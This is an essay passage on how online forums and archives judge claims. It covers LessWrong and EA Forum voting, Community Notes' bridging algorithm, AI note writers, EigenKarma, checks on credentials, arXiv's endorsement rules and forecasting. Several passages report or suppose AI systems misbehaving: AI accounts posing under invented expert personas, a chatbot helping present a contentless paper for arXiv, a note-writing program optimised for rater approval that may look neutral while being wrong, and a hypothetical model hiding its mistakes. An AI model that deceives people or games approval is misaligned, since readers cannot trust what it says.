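LessWrong's reactions partly solve the problem of comments with several claims. Readers can attach these small icons to a whole comment or, with what the team calls inline reacts, to a particular passage. A reader who accepts the outsider's statistics but doubts his explanation can mark the sentence containing the explanation. The team described the feature as an experiment in *Reacts now enabled on 100% of posts, though still just experimenting*. One user there worried that people could use a laughing icon to mock opponents, and pointed out that readers can downvote a bad reply but not a bad reaction. The EA Forum later adopted a smaller set of reactions for whole comments, combined them with agreement votes and dropped strong agreement votes.

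### Do the two scores still move together?

On the EA Forum, where karma and agreement are separate votes, a user who plotted the scores of comments from 2022 found a strong relationship between the two. Readers may be giving karma to comments because they agree with them, which the agreement vote was supposed to prevent. But true comments also tend to be more useful, so there would be some correlation even if people voted carefully.

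A third explanation is that some comments have more readers. If one in ten readers of each comment upvotes it and one in twenty votes to agree, a comment with 400 readers gets 40 upvotes and 20 agreement votes, and one with 40 readers gets 4 and 2. The two totals are perfectly correlated, although nobody has confused agreement with quality. A fairer test would compare the average karma vote with the average agreement vote on each comment, which removes the effect of audience size.

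One reader noticed that the comments with the most agreement that year all defended someone or something against criticism, mostly the leaders of effective altruism or things they had done. This is partly because threads about scandals attract many people. Still, high agreement on these comments mostly showed which side regular users were on, and a newcomer could have mistaken it for a sign that the comments were true.

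Comments whose karma and agreement scores diverge are probably more useful. Another user asked for a way to find comments with high karma and strongly negative agreement. Readers who upvote a comment they disagree with aren't rewarding it for taking their side, so it may contain an argument they hadn't heard. Community Notes applies a similar idea to millions of ratings.

### How Community Notes works

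On X, volunteers write short notes that correct a post or add context, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). When the system began on what was then Twitter in 2021, a majority of ratings decided which notes everyone could see. Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026) report in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* that the company replaced majority rule in March 2022 with bridging-based ranking, which rewards approval from people who usually disagree.

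The software starts by fitting a model to all the ratings:

predicted rating = *μ* + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ

Here *μ* is the overall mean, *i*ᵤ is the rater's leniency, *i*ₙ is the note's helpfulness, and *f*ᵤ and *f*ₙ are the viewpoints of the rater and the note. The software assigns similar viewpoints to people who rate the same notes in the same way, without any labels for who is left-wing or right-wing. If a rater and a note are on the same side, the last term is positive and raises the predicted rating. That term accounts for partisan support, so *i*ₙ measures the approval that viewpoint doesn't explain.

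Laprevotte (2026) explains in *Needs More Ratings* that a note appears publicly only if *i*ₙ is at least 0.40, *f*ₙ is between −0.5 and 0.5, and the note passes some other checks.

Suppose 100 people rate two notes. Eighty belong to camp A, with a viewpoint of +1, and twenty to camp B, with a viewpoint of −1. The overall mean is 0.3, and all the raters are equally lenient (*i*ᵤ = 0).

| | Camp A's average | Camp B's average | Average of all 100 | Helpfulness *i*ₙ | Viewpoint *f*ₙ |
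|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan note | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Bridging note | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.0 |

For the partisan note, the model predicts 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 1 from camp A and 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0 from camp B, which matches the ratings exactly. Both notes have the same average, but only the bridging note passes. Recruiting another thousand people from camp A wouldn't help the partisan note, because the model already predicts that they will like it.

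In practice the estimates are lower, since the software pulls them towards zero until a note has enough ratings. Laprevotte calculates that the effect on helpfulness is like adding about nine imaginary ratings that show no helpfulness at all. If a note has *k* ratings, and *r* is their average after subtracting the mean, leniency and viewpoint terms, then

*i*ₙ = *r* × *k* / (*k* + 9).

The bridging note has *r* = 0.5, so it scores 0.46 with its 100 ratings. With 20 ratings it would have scored 0.34, and it needs 36 ratings to reach 0.40. A note that every rater called helpful would have *r* = 0.7 and would reach 0.40 with 12 ratings.

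This keeps X from publishing a note just because three people happened to like it. But it also means that a mildly favourable rating can count against a note. In the example, a "somewhat helpful" rating is 0.2 above the overall mean, but because that is less than 0.40, it can pull a note that has just qualified back below the threshold.

### Accurate, effective and usually late

The notes that reach the public are mostly accurate, though estimates vary. In *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026), Miller, Baxter and colleagues, who work on Community Notes, cite a study by outside researchers in which 97% of the notes examined on COVID-19 and vaccines were entirely accurate. *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) is less favourable. Its AI-assisted check of health notes disagreed with human ratings of "helpful" in 11.7% of cases on relevance and 14.0% on correctness.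 Two experts reviewed 89 notes that raters had called helpful but the check had marked as incorrect, and the paper suggests that raters often reward fluent style over factual rigour, aWeakness that bluffers also exploit.

Notes are also more common on inaccurate posts. *Fact-check?* (2026) examined 19,042 posts whose accuracy users had asked about, and used X's chatbot Grok to rate them. Only 7.0% of the posts Grok rated inaccurate had a public note, compared with 1.6% of those it rated accurate. More than a third of the notes on accurate posts addressed framing, missing context or details rather than the main claim.

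Two studies summarised by Miller and colleagues found that reposts fell by 46% after a note was attached, and that notes reduced the spread of misleading posts by 62% on average. But notes appear late, an average of 26 hours after the post, and earlier research cited by Laprevotte found that about 80% of a post's engagement had happened by the time its note became visible. If reposts follow the same pattern, a 46% reduction in the remaining 20% lowers total reposts by only about 9%.

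Only 9% of proposed notes become public, and *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) reports that the share rated helpful had been falling since May 2024. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) describes how public notes can also disappear as new ratings arrive, until X fixes their status after two weeks.

Many of X's unpublished notes aren't controversial. Laprevotte looked at 529,847 unpublished notes that had passed every other test in a reconstruction of X's main model. About a third had favourable enough ratings, but too few of them. Among the older notes in this group, 44% received no further ratings from established raters after the first day. Laprevotte proposes publishing a note once the evidence for it is stronger than the evidence for five notes X has already published, with safeguards against notes that resemble rejected ones. In a test on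 past data, adding this rule to X's system would have published 39% more notes. Randomly chosen raters liked the additions about as much as the notes that only X's own system had published. However, the rule would also have made it easier for a few coordinated accounts to get a note published.

### AI writes, people rate

X has allowed AI programs to propose notes since September 2025. A new program must first submit 50 notes that pass automatic checks for working links, abuse and opinionated wording. After that, its daily limit depends on how human raters judge its notes. It can submit 50 a day if its helpful notes outnumber its unhelpful ones by 10% of the total, and 500 a day if the margin is 20%.

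In an early count, the Columbia Journalism Review found that eight AI accounts were writing 5% to 10% of the Community Notes that became visible on X each day. By May 2026, eight AI contributors were writing 50.3% of them, according to Indicator, a publication that covers online deception. Indicator objected that a project meant to broaden the range of voices now depends on a handful of hobbyists and researchers. Keith Coleman, who runs the programme, answered that people clearly value the notes.

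Miller and colleagues report that in June 2026 a single program built by X's team wrote 52% of the notes that became public, though its notes received only 22% of all ratings. It achieves this partly by predicting what raters will like. It drafts several notes, discards those that seem unlikely to succeed, and deletes published drafts if the first few ratings are bad. On 42% of posts with a public note, no person had proposed one.

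In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) compared 1,614 notes that their own AI writer produced over three months with 1,332 human notes on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings. A smaller share of the AI notes became public (13.07% against 18.02%). But AI writers could see a post only after enough users had flagged it, so their notes usually came later and received a median of 22 ratings against 51. Raters on the left, in the centre and on the right all preferred the AI notes, with the largest difference in the centre. When Li and Bakker counted only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes still had higher helpfulness scores (0.21 against 0.18).

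Raters said the AI notes were more neutral and better sourced. But a program trained to win approval from both camps may learn to write notes that seem neutral and well sourced even when they are wrong. Raters can catch this only if they open the sources, and X has few other checks on whether a note is true.

### Would it work for a dispute about AI?

Bridging could help on a forum about AI risk, which has its own camps, such as people who expect advanced AI to be very hard to control and people who expect current methods to do much of what is needed. Suppose 80% of users believe that the model in the four strangers' posts hides its mistakes. When the bluffer repeats this belief, the majority upvotes him and the sceptics don't. His post then has a voting pattern like that of the partisan note in the table, so it loses its advantage.

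The specialist's post also reports that the model hides its mistakes, so if sceptics vote against that conclusion, bridging will hold her post down in the ranking too. A forum could reduce this problem by using agreement votes to work out people's viewpoints and karma votes to rank the posts. Sceptics could then upvote her careful description of the experiment while disagreeing with what she concludes from it. Neither LessWrong nor the EA Forum ranks posts this way.

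Agreement between camps is weaker evidence in a technical dispute than it may seem. Left-wing and right-wing raters on X have different sources and motives, so a claim that both accept has convinced people with different reasons to doubt it. But optimists and pessimists about AI may have read the same papers and trusted the same faulty benchmark. If the outsider is right about the scoring error, both camps could be wrong.

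Bridging does little for a lone dissenter, because it can help a minority view only when some people on the other side already see its merit. Suppose 30 people rate his post and only three, all statisticians, find it helpful. The average rating is 0.1, which is 0.2 below the mean in the earlier example, so his post fails just as it would under majority rule. If the other 27 come from both camps, their rejection even looks impartial.

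Technical claims are also harder to rate. *The Laziness of the Crowd* (2026) found that when a claim was difficult to check, raters were more likely to complain that a note missed key points, but no more likely to call the note incorrect. The paper interprets this to mean that evidence against such claims exists but is incomplete, so nobody can write the short, complete rebuttal that raters like. Most objections to a claim about future AI systems would have this problem. Researchers quoted by Fortune (2025) have long warned that Community Notes works best where there is broad consensus.

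*Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) analysed 212.9 million ratings and found that X published 21.7% of notes on AI and technology, twice the overall rate of 10.85%. The rate for notes about scams was even higher. This doesn't settle whether notes would work as well for claims about AI risk, because many notes on AI may concern things like fake pictures, where a source can show the original, whereas nobody can look up whether a training method will fail in five years.

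The same study found that X's single scale of viewpoints leaves out a second kind of disagreement, which Andreou and Sirivianos interpret as trust in institutions. Among notes that had at least 100 ratings and barely divided left and right, X published 71.5% of those that also caused little disagreement on the second scale, and 11.7% of those that caused the most. Some of the rejected notes may have been less helpful, since a model with both scales also gave them low scores. A forum on AI could face a similar problem if its members disagreed separately about how dangerous AI is and how far to trust the companies building it. It would have to decide which of the two disagreements a post needs to bridge.

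A more basic problem for a small forum is that it has few voters. If all five voters on a comment find it helpful, X's formula gives it 0.7 × 5/14 = 0.25, well below the threshold. The forum could pull scores towards zero less strongly, but then two or three people would decide the result. Greek notes on X also have a small pool of raters. They received a median of 19 ratings, compared with 37 for all notes, and X published 7.76% of them. After adjusting for the number of ratings, Andreou and Sirivianos put the rate at 11.68%, close to the global figure, so most of the shortfall came from a lack of raters.

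Small numbers also make manipulation easier. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, note that X's model treats new raters as neutral until it has enough data on them, and that neutral raters have the most effect on a note's helpfulness score. On a forum with open registration, someone could create new accounts to pose as neutral raters. Laprevotte found in tests that even on X, one established account could suppress 24.4% of the notes it targeted. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) finds, using simulated raters, that a coordinated minority of 5% to 20% can keep helpful notes from appearing.

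Goyal and colleagues propose giving more influence to raters whose past ratings, after removing the effect of viewpoint, match the note scores that the model learns from everyone. In their tests on popular notes, this made coordinated attacks less effective and reached the same accuracy with 26% to 40% fewer ratings, which would appeal to a small forum. They had no independent record of which notes were good, so they measured accuracy as closeness to the score a note eventually gets from many raters. A reader who regularly spotted errors that everyone else missed would look like a poor judge and lose influence. *Bridging Systems* (2023), an earlier paper on the whole approach, lists which standard to use for judging such systems among its open questions.

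### Counting only the votes of people you trust

EigenKarma scores a post differently for each reader, according to whom that reader trusts. When a reader upvotes someone, the software records a little trust in that person and a smaller amount in the people that person has upvoted. Volunteers built a prototype, made it available through a website and a Discord bot, and tried it in a few small communities. They hoped forums and grant programmes would use it too.

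A simplified version shows how the trust spreads. Suppose a reader has given 60% of their upvotes to Ana and 40% to Ben, so their trust in the two is 0.6 and 0.4. Each person passes on half of the trust they receive, divided among the people they have upvoted. Ana has given half her upvotes to Chen, and Ben has given him a quarter. The reader has never heard of Chen, but their trust in him is

0.5 × (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.25) = 0.2.

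Now suppose someone creates a thousand fake accounts that all upvote one another. On an ordinary forum they might collect a great deal of karma. Here they have none for this reader, because no one in the reader's network has upvoted them. If Ben is careless and gives one of them 5% of his upvotes, that account receives 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.01. It can pass half of this to the other fakes, which can pass on half again, but the total never exceeds

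0.01 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …) = 0.02.

The thousand accounts together have a tenth of Chen's trust, and creating another thousand wouldn't change that. The attacker has to fool real people, which is harder than registering accounts, though an attacker with a fluent language model may be able to do it.

The same mechanism reduces the influence of opponents. If the members of two equally large camps give 90% of their upvotes to their own side, the halving rule places about 83% of a reader's trust in the reader's own camp and 17% in the other. An opponent's vote therefore counts about a fifth as much as an ally's, even though the reader never chose to ignore anyone. Bridging would treat the opponent's approval as more informative than the ally's.

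One commenter on the proposal worried about gatekeeping, groupthink and privacy. Another replied that tribalism exists anyway, and that separating people who despise each other may even be good. Separation might make a forum more pleasant, but it would leave outsiders talking mostly to people who already doubted the majority view. The privacy problem is more concrete, because anyone using the prototype could open a blank account, upvote one person, and see roughly whom that person trusted. The developers thought participation would have to be voluntary and that the system would probably leave out negative votes.

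Newcomers have the hardest time because they start with a trust of zero for every reader. This is true of both a new specialist and a new automated account, and their trust stays at zero for a given reader until someone in that reader's network happens to find their work and upvote it.

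## Verified credentials and vouching

The specialist has no karma when she joins a forum, and under EigenKarma she would have no trust either. But she has a job testing AI models and perhaps a doctorate, and readers who could be sure of these would have a reason to take her first post seriously. Forums and archives let people state or prove facts about themselves in ways that range from an unchecked line in a profile to a cryptographic proof of being one real person. Methods toward the end of that range are mostly harder to fake, but proof of being one real person doesn't show what that person knows.

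### Essjay's doctorate

Anyone can write "PhD in machine learning" in a LessWrong profile, so the claim is weak evidence of expertise, though it can still sway readers. The AI accounts in the Zurich experiment made similar claims under invented personas.

Wikipedia's best-known impostor, an editor called Essjay, claimed to be a tenured professor of religion with a doctorate in theology and a degree in canon law. The New Yorker repeated this claim in a July 2006 article about Wikipedia. Early in 2007 he admitted that he was Ryan Jordan, a 24-year-old with no advanced degree who had never taught. By then he held some of the site's most trusted positions, and Wikia, a company co-founded by Wikipedia co-founder Jimmy Wales, had hired him.

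Jordan had used the invented career in arguments. In a 2005 dispute over the article on the imprimatur, the Catholic Church's official permission to print a book, he cited *Catholicism for Dummies* and told the other editors that he often assigned it to his students and would stake his doctorate on it. A beginner's guide would not normally settle a point of church law, but his claimed credentials made a weak source seem stronger. An editor who knew canon law could have answered with a better source, but most editors had little reason to challenge a professor.

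Wales at first said he regarded the persona as a pseudonym and had no problem with it. In March 2007 he asked Jordan to resign, after learning that Jordan had used the false qualifications in disputes over articles. The two reactions are more consistent than they look, because readers can still judge an argument without knowing the writer's real name, but a false degree gives them a bad reason to accept it.

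Wales then suggested that Wikipedia check the qualifications of editors who chose to claim them. Editors discussed several versions of the proposal and adopted none. Florence Devouard, who chaired the foundation behind Wikipedia, preferred to enforce the rule that editors cite their sources. Wikipedia can do without credentials because it requires published sources and forbids original research, so anyone who doubts a professor's claim can check the source. LessWrong and the Alignment Forum mostly publish original research, so a reader who doubts a specialist's claim there often has no other source to check.

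### Labels that moderators check

Reddit's r/science lets members apply for a label showing their degree and field, such as "PhD | Neuroscience". The member sends the moderators proof, for example a photograph of a diploma, a business card or a message from a university address. The moderators keep the proof confidential, so readers can see what the person studied without learning who they are.

Asking for a document such as a diploma takes little of a moderator's time, and it stops people who would lie in a profile but wouldn't commit forgery. But image generators can now produce a convincing diploma at almost no cost. A message from a work address is probably better evidence, since the sender has to control the account. Even a genuine label doesn't show that the comment next to it draws on the person's expertise. A neuroscientist may be writing about diets or earthquakes, and a hurried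 reader may notice only the "PhD".

On r/AskHistorians, moderators award subject labels to members who have already written several thorough, well-sourced answers on that subject. A degree is neither required nor sufficient. The same approach would suit an outsider who has no qualification in AI but could show moderators three careful analyses of test results.

Someone has to read the sample answers and know enough to recognise a good one. Historians can compare an answer with a large published literature. The EA Forum, with a little over 1.5 full-time staff, would have to grade answers to questions on which the leading researchers disagree. An applicant without expertise could also have a language model write the answers, so graders would need to check the sources too.

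### Membership of the Alignment Forum

The Alignment Forum's moderators choose its members, usually by inviting them. Members' votes count towards the site's own karma. Because members can also promote other people's posts and comments from LessWrong, the moderators describe a member as more like a curator than an author, and compare membership to a seat on a conference committee. When the moderators explained this in 2021, most people with posts on the forum were non-members whose work someone else had promoted. A few members did nearly all the promoting. One member said they had occasionally promoted other people's comments but never posts.

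A public complaint led to an explanation of how people became members of the Alignment Forum. A doctoral student working on interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, had applied for membership twice in 2020 and again the following winter or spring without getting an answer. Meanwhile he co-wrote a review of the field that summarized 70 recent papers. His co-author's account was used to post it on the Forum, and he couldn't reply to the comments. When the co-author asked on his behalf, a moderator said that people mainly became members by posting on LessWrong. Nobody was in charge of adding members at the time.

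The student concluded that the forum had been closed to the public for at least six months. He thought academics, many of whom already considered AI safety a fringe subject, would respect it less if they found out. He also warned that a system depending so much on personal trust could look like an old boys' club.

The team apologised and said applicants were never meant to get a reply. Moderators consulted the applications when they next sent invitations, and they almost never invited anyone without a long record of alignment work they thought was good. A software fault had stopped the student from answering comments. Almost all the researchers the team consulted before the launch had said they wouldn't take part in an open forum, so the team saw the restriction as most of what the site offered researchers.

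The student wanted at least a short reason for each refusal, and suggested trial memberships. The team feared that people would resent losing membership after a trial, and estimated that giving feedback on every submission would take two or three full-time staff. It proposed instead that authors post on LessWrong and ask the moderators for a decision if nobody promoted the post within a day. The moderators were getting one or two such requests a month and said they could easily handle ten times as many.

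They had also considered the student and decided that he didn't yet qualify, but admitted in the same reply that they knew little of the literature on his specialty and might later feel silly about the decision. Moderators who select by invitation can only recognise the kinds of expertise they already know something about, so they may turn down an outsider from a neglected specialty for reasons unrelated to his work.

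One of the forum's designers explained that the standards were opaque because it is hard to say in advance who is suitable. The team had tried to compensate by making membership matter as little as possible, but the designer conceded that this wasn't working. Another commenter said the forum had made alignment discussions much easier for the public to read, but that academics wouldn't see it as easier to write for. Anyone can submit a paper to a conference, whereas the route through LessWrong isn't obvious to people who don't already know about it.

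An invitation is hard to get by bluffing, because moderators look at a person's earlier work and sometimes ask other researchers about it. A patient bluffer could still try the usual routes, which a moderator once listed as writing LessWrong comments good enough to promote, being known for alignment work, and going to certain events. All three favour real researchers, but also people who get on well with the researchers already there.

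### Endorsement on arXiv

arXiv, the archive where physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists share papers before peer review, has tried vouching on a much larger scale. An author who submits to a subject for the first time may need an endorsement from someone who has recently published several papers there. The endorser should know the author or see the paper, and should refuse if the author is unfamiliar with the basic facts of the field. The endorser doesn't have to read the paper in detail or check that it is correct.

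For years, newcomers could avoid this step if they had an email address at a recognised institution. Paul Ginsparg, who founded arXiv in 1991, told Singh (2025) that when his son asked a chatbot how to publicise a new theory of the universe, it produced a professional-looking paper with no technical content in under five minutes. It also recommended arXiv and advised registering with an institutional address. Singh considers such addresses unreliable evidence, partly because alumni and hospital staff have them too. The hospital statistician among the four strangers might have got in that way.

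Ginsparg describes arXiv's traditional check as "career review". An experienced moderator could glance at an abstract and tell whether its author knew the field. With AI-written papers, the abstract and even individual paragraphs may look reasonable, and the gaps show only when someone tries to follow the argument. Ginsparg thinks polished prose might become a sign of poor work.

arXiv responded with four changes in less than a year.

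| Date | New rule |
|---|---|
| 31 October 2025 | Reviews and position papers in computer science need proof of acceptance by a peer-reviewed journal or conference |
| 21 January 2026 | An institutional email address no longer qualifies a new author by itself |
| May 2026 | Authors who submit unchecked AI output can receive a one-year ban |
| 1 October 2026 | Each person can submit two papers a month and have three active submissions at a time |

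Gault (2026) reports that new arXiv authors have needed an endorsement from an existing author since January. Some can still get it automatically, which in mathematics requires both an institutional address and a paper that a co-author has already submitted, according to arXiv's help page *Math Endorsement*. This helps a student whose supervisor publishes on arXiv, but not someone working alone.

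Vouching means that established members stake some of their own standing on a newcomer, and arXiv's endorsers stake rather little. Their endorsements are confidential, though arXiv can take away their right to endorse. A larger stake would make them more careful, but it would also make them avoid strangers. Suppose an endorser values helping a newcomer at *v*, believes there is a probability *q* that the newcomer is a fraud, and would lose *L* if so. Endorsing is worthwhile only if

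*q* < *v*/*L*.

If *L* is four times *v*, the endorser will accept anyone they think is less than 25% likely to be a fraud. If *L* is twenty times *v*, the limit is 5%. A professor might put the chance at 10% for a hospital statistician they don't know who writes to ask for an endorsement. The professor would endorse him under the lighter penalty and refuse under the heavier one, even though nine out of ten such people would be honest. The professor would endorse their own students under either penalty.

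Independent researchers complained about endorsement even before the January change. In *Open Letter* (2026), one of them describes disclosing a disability to arXiv's support staff, telling them the requirement put some people at an unfair disadvantage, and asking for an accommodation. The staff replied that they couldn't make exceptions and had no list of endorsers beyond the information on the site. The researcher had also proposed that arXiv hold a first submission provisionally and review it internally, but reports getting no answer to that proposal. This is one side's account, although the researcher published the full exchange. Anyone without colleagues in a field will face a similar problem, because they have to ask strangers for endorsement and arXiv considers it inappropriate to email many of them at once.

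A dishonest author who gets onto arXiv could endorse others. arXiv slows this down by counting only papers at least three months old when it decides who can endorse. Some people instead use other researchers' names. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, told CERN Courier (2026) that submitters with no connection to a large research collaboration had listed it as an author without informing it.

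### Bans for unchecked AI output

An endorser vouches for an author once, but the author may submit papers for decades. In May, arXiv added a penalty that applies to authors who can already submit. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs the computer science section, wrote on X that authors who clearly hadn't checked a language model's output couldn't be trusted about anything else in the paper. 404 Media quotes his examples of clear evidence, which include references to papers that don't exist and a chatbot's leftover instruction to replace the numbers in a table with real ones.

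Anthony Ha reported for TechCrunch that a moderator has to flag the paper and a section chair has to confirm the evidence, and that authors can appeal. Dietterich said that after a ban, authors would need a peer-reviewed venue to accept each paper before it could go on arXiv. But Sigurðsson told CERN Courier that this condition applies in some cases and typically ends after three papers.

The rule is useful because moderators can apply it without judging the science. Anyone can look up whether a cited paper exists, whatever its author believes about AI risk. But the rule catches only careless people. A bluffer who deletes the chatbot's remarks and checks every reference will pass, even if the experiment is invented.

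Anna Abalkina, who studies research fraud at the Free University of Berlin, welcomed the ban as a measure aimed mainly at paper mills, businesses that produce fake papers for sale. Reese Richardson of Northwestern University doubted that arXiv could enforce it. His argument, quoted in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026), draws on an estimate that papers posted on four preprint servers in 2025 contained nearly 150,000 invented references. He argued that thousands of papers with such references would appear on arXiv every year, and that staff would have to decide each case and hear the appeals.

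If arXiv punishes only a few of these authors, the others have little to fear. Habryka's reasoning about penalties on LessWrong applies here too. A 2% chance of a ban will deter an author who gains *g* from a padded publication list only if the author would lose more than 50*g* from the ban. A working computer scientist might lose that much from a year without arXiv, but someone who wanted one impressive-looking paper would lose almost nothing.

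### Two papers a month

In September 2026 arXiv received a record 40,363 submissions, almost twice as many as two years earlier, which led to nearly 9,000 support tickets. The next day, arXiv limited everyone to two submissions a month. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, explains that practical limits used to restrict how fast anyone could write papers, and volunteer moderators restrained the few people who far exceeded them. The new rule is a stopgap while arXiv improves its tools and decides what to expect of authors who use AI. In a statement that Gault quotes, Dietterich said that a fairly small proportion of authors were sending large numbers of poor papers, which could delay everyone else's by days or weeks.

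Submissions rose another 4.4% from September to October, to 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). If nobody exceeded the limit, at least 21,076 people submitted those papers. A limit per person can't do much about growth from new submitters, who Ginsparg said in 2025 were the main source of the surge.

The October figure doesn't prove that the limit failed, because one month is a short test and submissions might have risen faster without the limit. The limit was also meant to save moderators' time, so shorter delays and fewer poor papers from the same authors would be better measures of success than the total.

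The sharpest criticism came from Avasthi (2026), a supporter of open science who disclosed that Claude had organised her complaints into a blog post. She argues that arXiv identified a small group of offenders and then restricted everybody. The limit of two submissions a month can affect a laboratory that finishes three papers at once after two years' work, or a student who wants to post several thesis chapters. Rejected papers also count towards the limit, so an author with an unusual idea may decide not to risk a submission on it.

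Only the person who submits a paper uses up a place. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get round the rule by taking turns submitting, and Avasthi points out that a paper mill can do the same. An independent researcher with no co-authors can't, so the limit may be strictest for people who already had the most trouble finding an endorser.

Avasthi would rather give priority to papers that link their claims to raw data, code and a record of how the work developed. Providing these is the costly signal described in the first section, and unlike endorsement, it doesn't depend on who the author knows. The outsider could supply all of them because he used public test results. The specialist would wait in the slow queue because her employer won't release the logs.

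### Proof of being one person

A limit of two papers per person works only if arXiv can tell when two accounts belong to the same person. Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig and colleagues proposed a general solution in *Personhood Credentials* (2024). A personhood credential would let someone prove to a website that they are a real person without revealing who they are.

An issuer, which could be a government office, first checks that an applicant is a real person who doesn't already hold one of its credentials. The check might take place face to face, since AI systems can't turn up at a counter. The applicant's phone then stores a secret number. When the person joins a website, the phone proves mathematically that the number belongs to a valid credential, without disclosing it, and calculates a pseudonym for that site. In a simplified form,

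pseudonym = *f*(secret number, name of site),

where *f* is a function that nobody can feasibly run backwards. The same person always gets the same pseudonym on LessWrong, so a second account there would be obvious. On Reddit they would have a different one, and the two sites couldn't connect them even with the issuer's help.

This would have helped against Eugine_Nier, LessWrong's mass downvoter, by limiting him to one account and letting moderators keep him out without learning his name. In the earlier voting example, it would also reduce the influence of one man posing as thirty colleagues with thirty email addresses, while still letting thirty real statisticians vote.

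People can still buy, borrow or steal the credential, as they can a passport. If a site accepts three issuers, one person might obtain three accounts, which is still far fewer than twenty. People who lack documents, live far from an issuer or distrust governments would have trouble joining. A mistaken ban would also be much more serious, because the banned person couldn't just open a new account.

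A personhood credential shows that a person owns the account, but it doesn't verify what the account posts. Someone running an automated account could get a credential in the normal way and keep posting invented experiments, though from one account instead of fifty.

### What a credential in AI risk would certify

A medical licence shows that someone has passed examinations on material that most doctors accept. People who study AI risk disagree about what such an examination should contain, and even the vocabulary is not widely shared. In Severin Field's 2025 survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, only 21% of the 111 AI experts who took part had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources. Writers on LessWrong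 have treated this idea as basic for well over a decade.

Field also found that the experts who worried least about catastrophe tended to be the least familiar with such concepts. A LessWrong regular could conclude that reading more would make them worry more, but it might also be that experts who already worry are more likely to look up the literature. A survey taken at one time can't show which explanation is right. Still, 78% of participants agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so many of them took the subject seriously without knowing its terms.

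A forum that certified people for knowing its concepts would exclude many who build AI systems and disagree with its conclusions, but it would certify a bluffer who had been reading for months. Requiring a machine-learning degree would exclude Yudkowsky, who doesn't have one.

Which qualification is useful also depends on the claim. In the dispute over whether the AI model hides its mistakes, the specialist's experience helps readers trust her description of the tests. If the supposed hiding comes from a scoring error, a statistics degree is more useful than a job at an AI company. Neither is much evidence that someone can predict what AI systems will do in ten years. Forecasting scores might help there, though few people have a long record on such questions.

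A label such as "AI expert" would hide these differences. A forum could instead state what it had checked and when, for example "tests language models at an AI company; employment confirmed in June 2026". Readers could then judge whether the job was relevant and see that the author had a stake in the industry's reputation. Moderators would need to renew these labels because people change jobs, but they can confirm one from a work email address without judging anyone's research.

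### Impostors, outsiders and anonymous critics

Some of the people with the most to report have good reason to hide their names. An employee may know that a safety test was badly run, and a researcher may want to criticise the foundation that pays their salary. A forum that required real names would probably lose these people before it lost many of those who pretend to expertise, who often have less at stake.

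Private checks like r/science's let such people have both a credential and a pseudonym, but they could still be identified. The more a label reveals, the fewer people it could describe. Suppose 400 people test models at AI companies, a tenth of them work on long tasks, and a tenth of those trained as statisticians. A label with all three facts leaves four candidates, and their employer knows all of them. A vaguer label would be safer for a whistleblower but less persuasive. The moderators would also hold a record linking names to pseudonyms, which someone could steal or a court could demand.

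A pseudonymous writer can also earn a reputation without any credential. Readers have followed Gwern's work under that name for more than a decade, and a photograph of a diploma would add little to what they can judge from the work itself. But building such a reputation takes years, so it doesn't help a specialist who has a result to report this week.

If most real experts get a voluntary label, readers may start to assume that anyone without it has something to hide. An outsider could still post his reanalysis, which a requirement would prevent, but he might find that nobody opened it. In Spence's model of the job market, employers who expect able people to have degrees similarly draw conclusions about people without them.

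Checking credentials would also miss much of the bluffing on these forums. Essjay made a specific claim that an email to a university could have disproved. The bluffer among the four strangers only hints at experience, so a moderator has nothing to verify. Other bluffers have real doctorates but are too sure of themselves outside their subject.

That makes it hard to justify excluding everyone without credentials, at least on a forum where readers mostly judge arguments. A narrower rule, close to the one Wikipedia's editors declined to adopt, would burden outsiders less. People could post under any name and without qualifications, but someone who wrote "I have tested these models for years" as a reason to believe them would have to let a moderator confirm it privately or remove the sentence. The specialist could keep her sentence and her pseudonym after a private check, and the statistician's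 post would need no check if it relied only on public data.

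## Track records: forecasts, bets and later review

Many posts about AI risk are predictions. The most direct evidence that someone predicts well is a track record of past claims scored against what happened, but few claims on these forums are definite enough to score.

### Turning a claim into a forecast

The outsider thinks the AI model loses track of its earlier steps and isn't hiding anything. Nobody can score that claim until he adds a clear question, a probability, a date and a judge. He could write that if anyone reruns the public test before 30 June 2027, with the scoring error fixed, the model will appear to hide a mistake in fewer than 2% of tasks. He could add that he is 90% sure, and that the people who maintain the test should decide. He should also say what happens if nobody reruns the test by then. Usually, the forecast doesn't count.

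When a forecasting question contains a disputed term, it matters who judges the outcome. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) mentions a question about whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Naming Bostrom avoids an argument about the definition of AGI, but it means forecasters are partly predicting one man's opinion.

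A forecast with a number and a date can still be hard to grade if nobody agreed beforehand how close it had to be. One example is the prediction by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, that AI revenue would reach a rate of $100 billion a year by mid-2026. *How did Leopold do*, an EA Forum post that graded the essay, called this his clearest miss, because the best figure its author could find was $60 billion. A reader replied that being off by less than a factor of two didn't seem so bad, and the author agreed that the rating was a bit harsh and softened the wording. A later scorecard, *Situational Awareness: a two-year scorecard*, still did not count the prediction as a success.

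### Scoring ten forecasts

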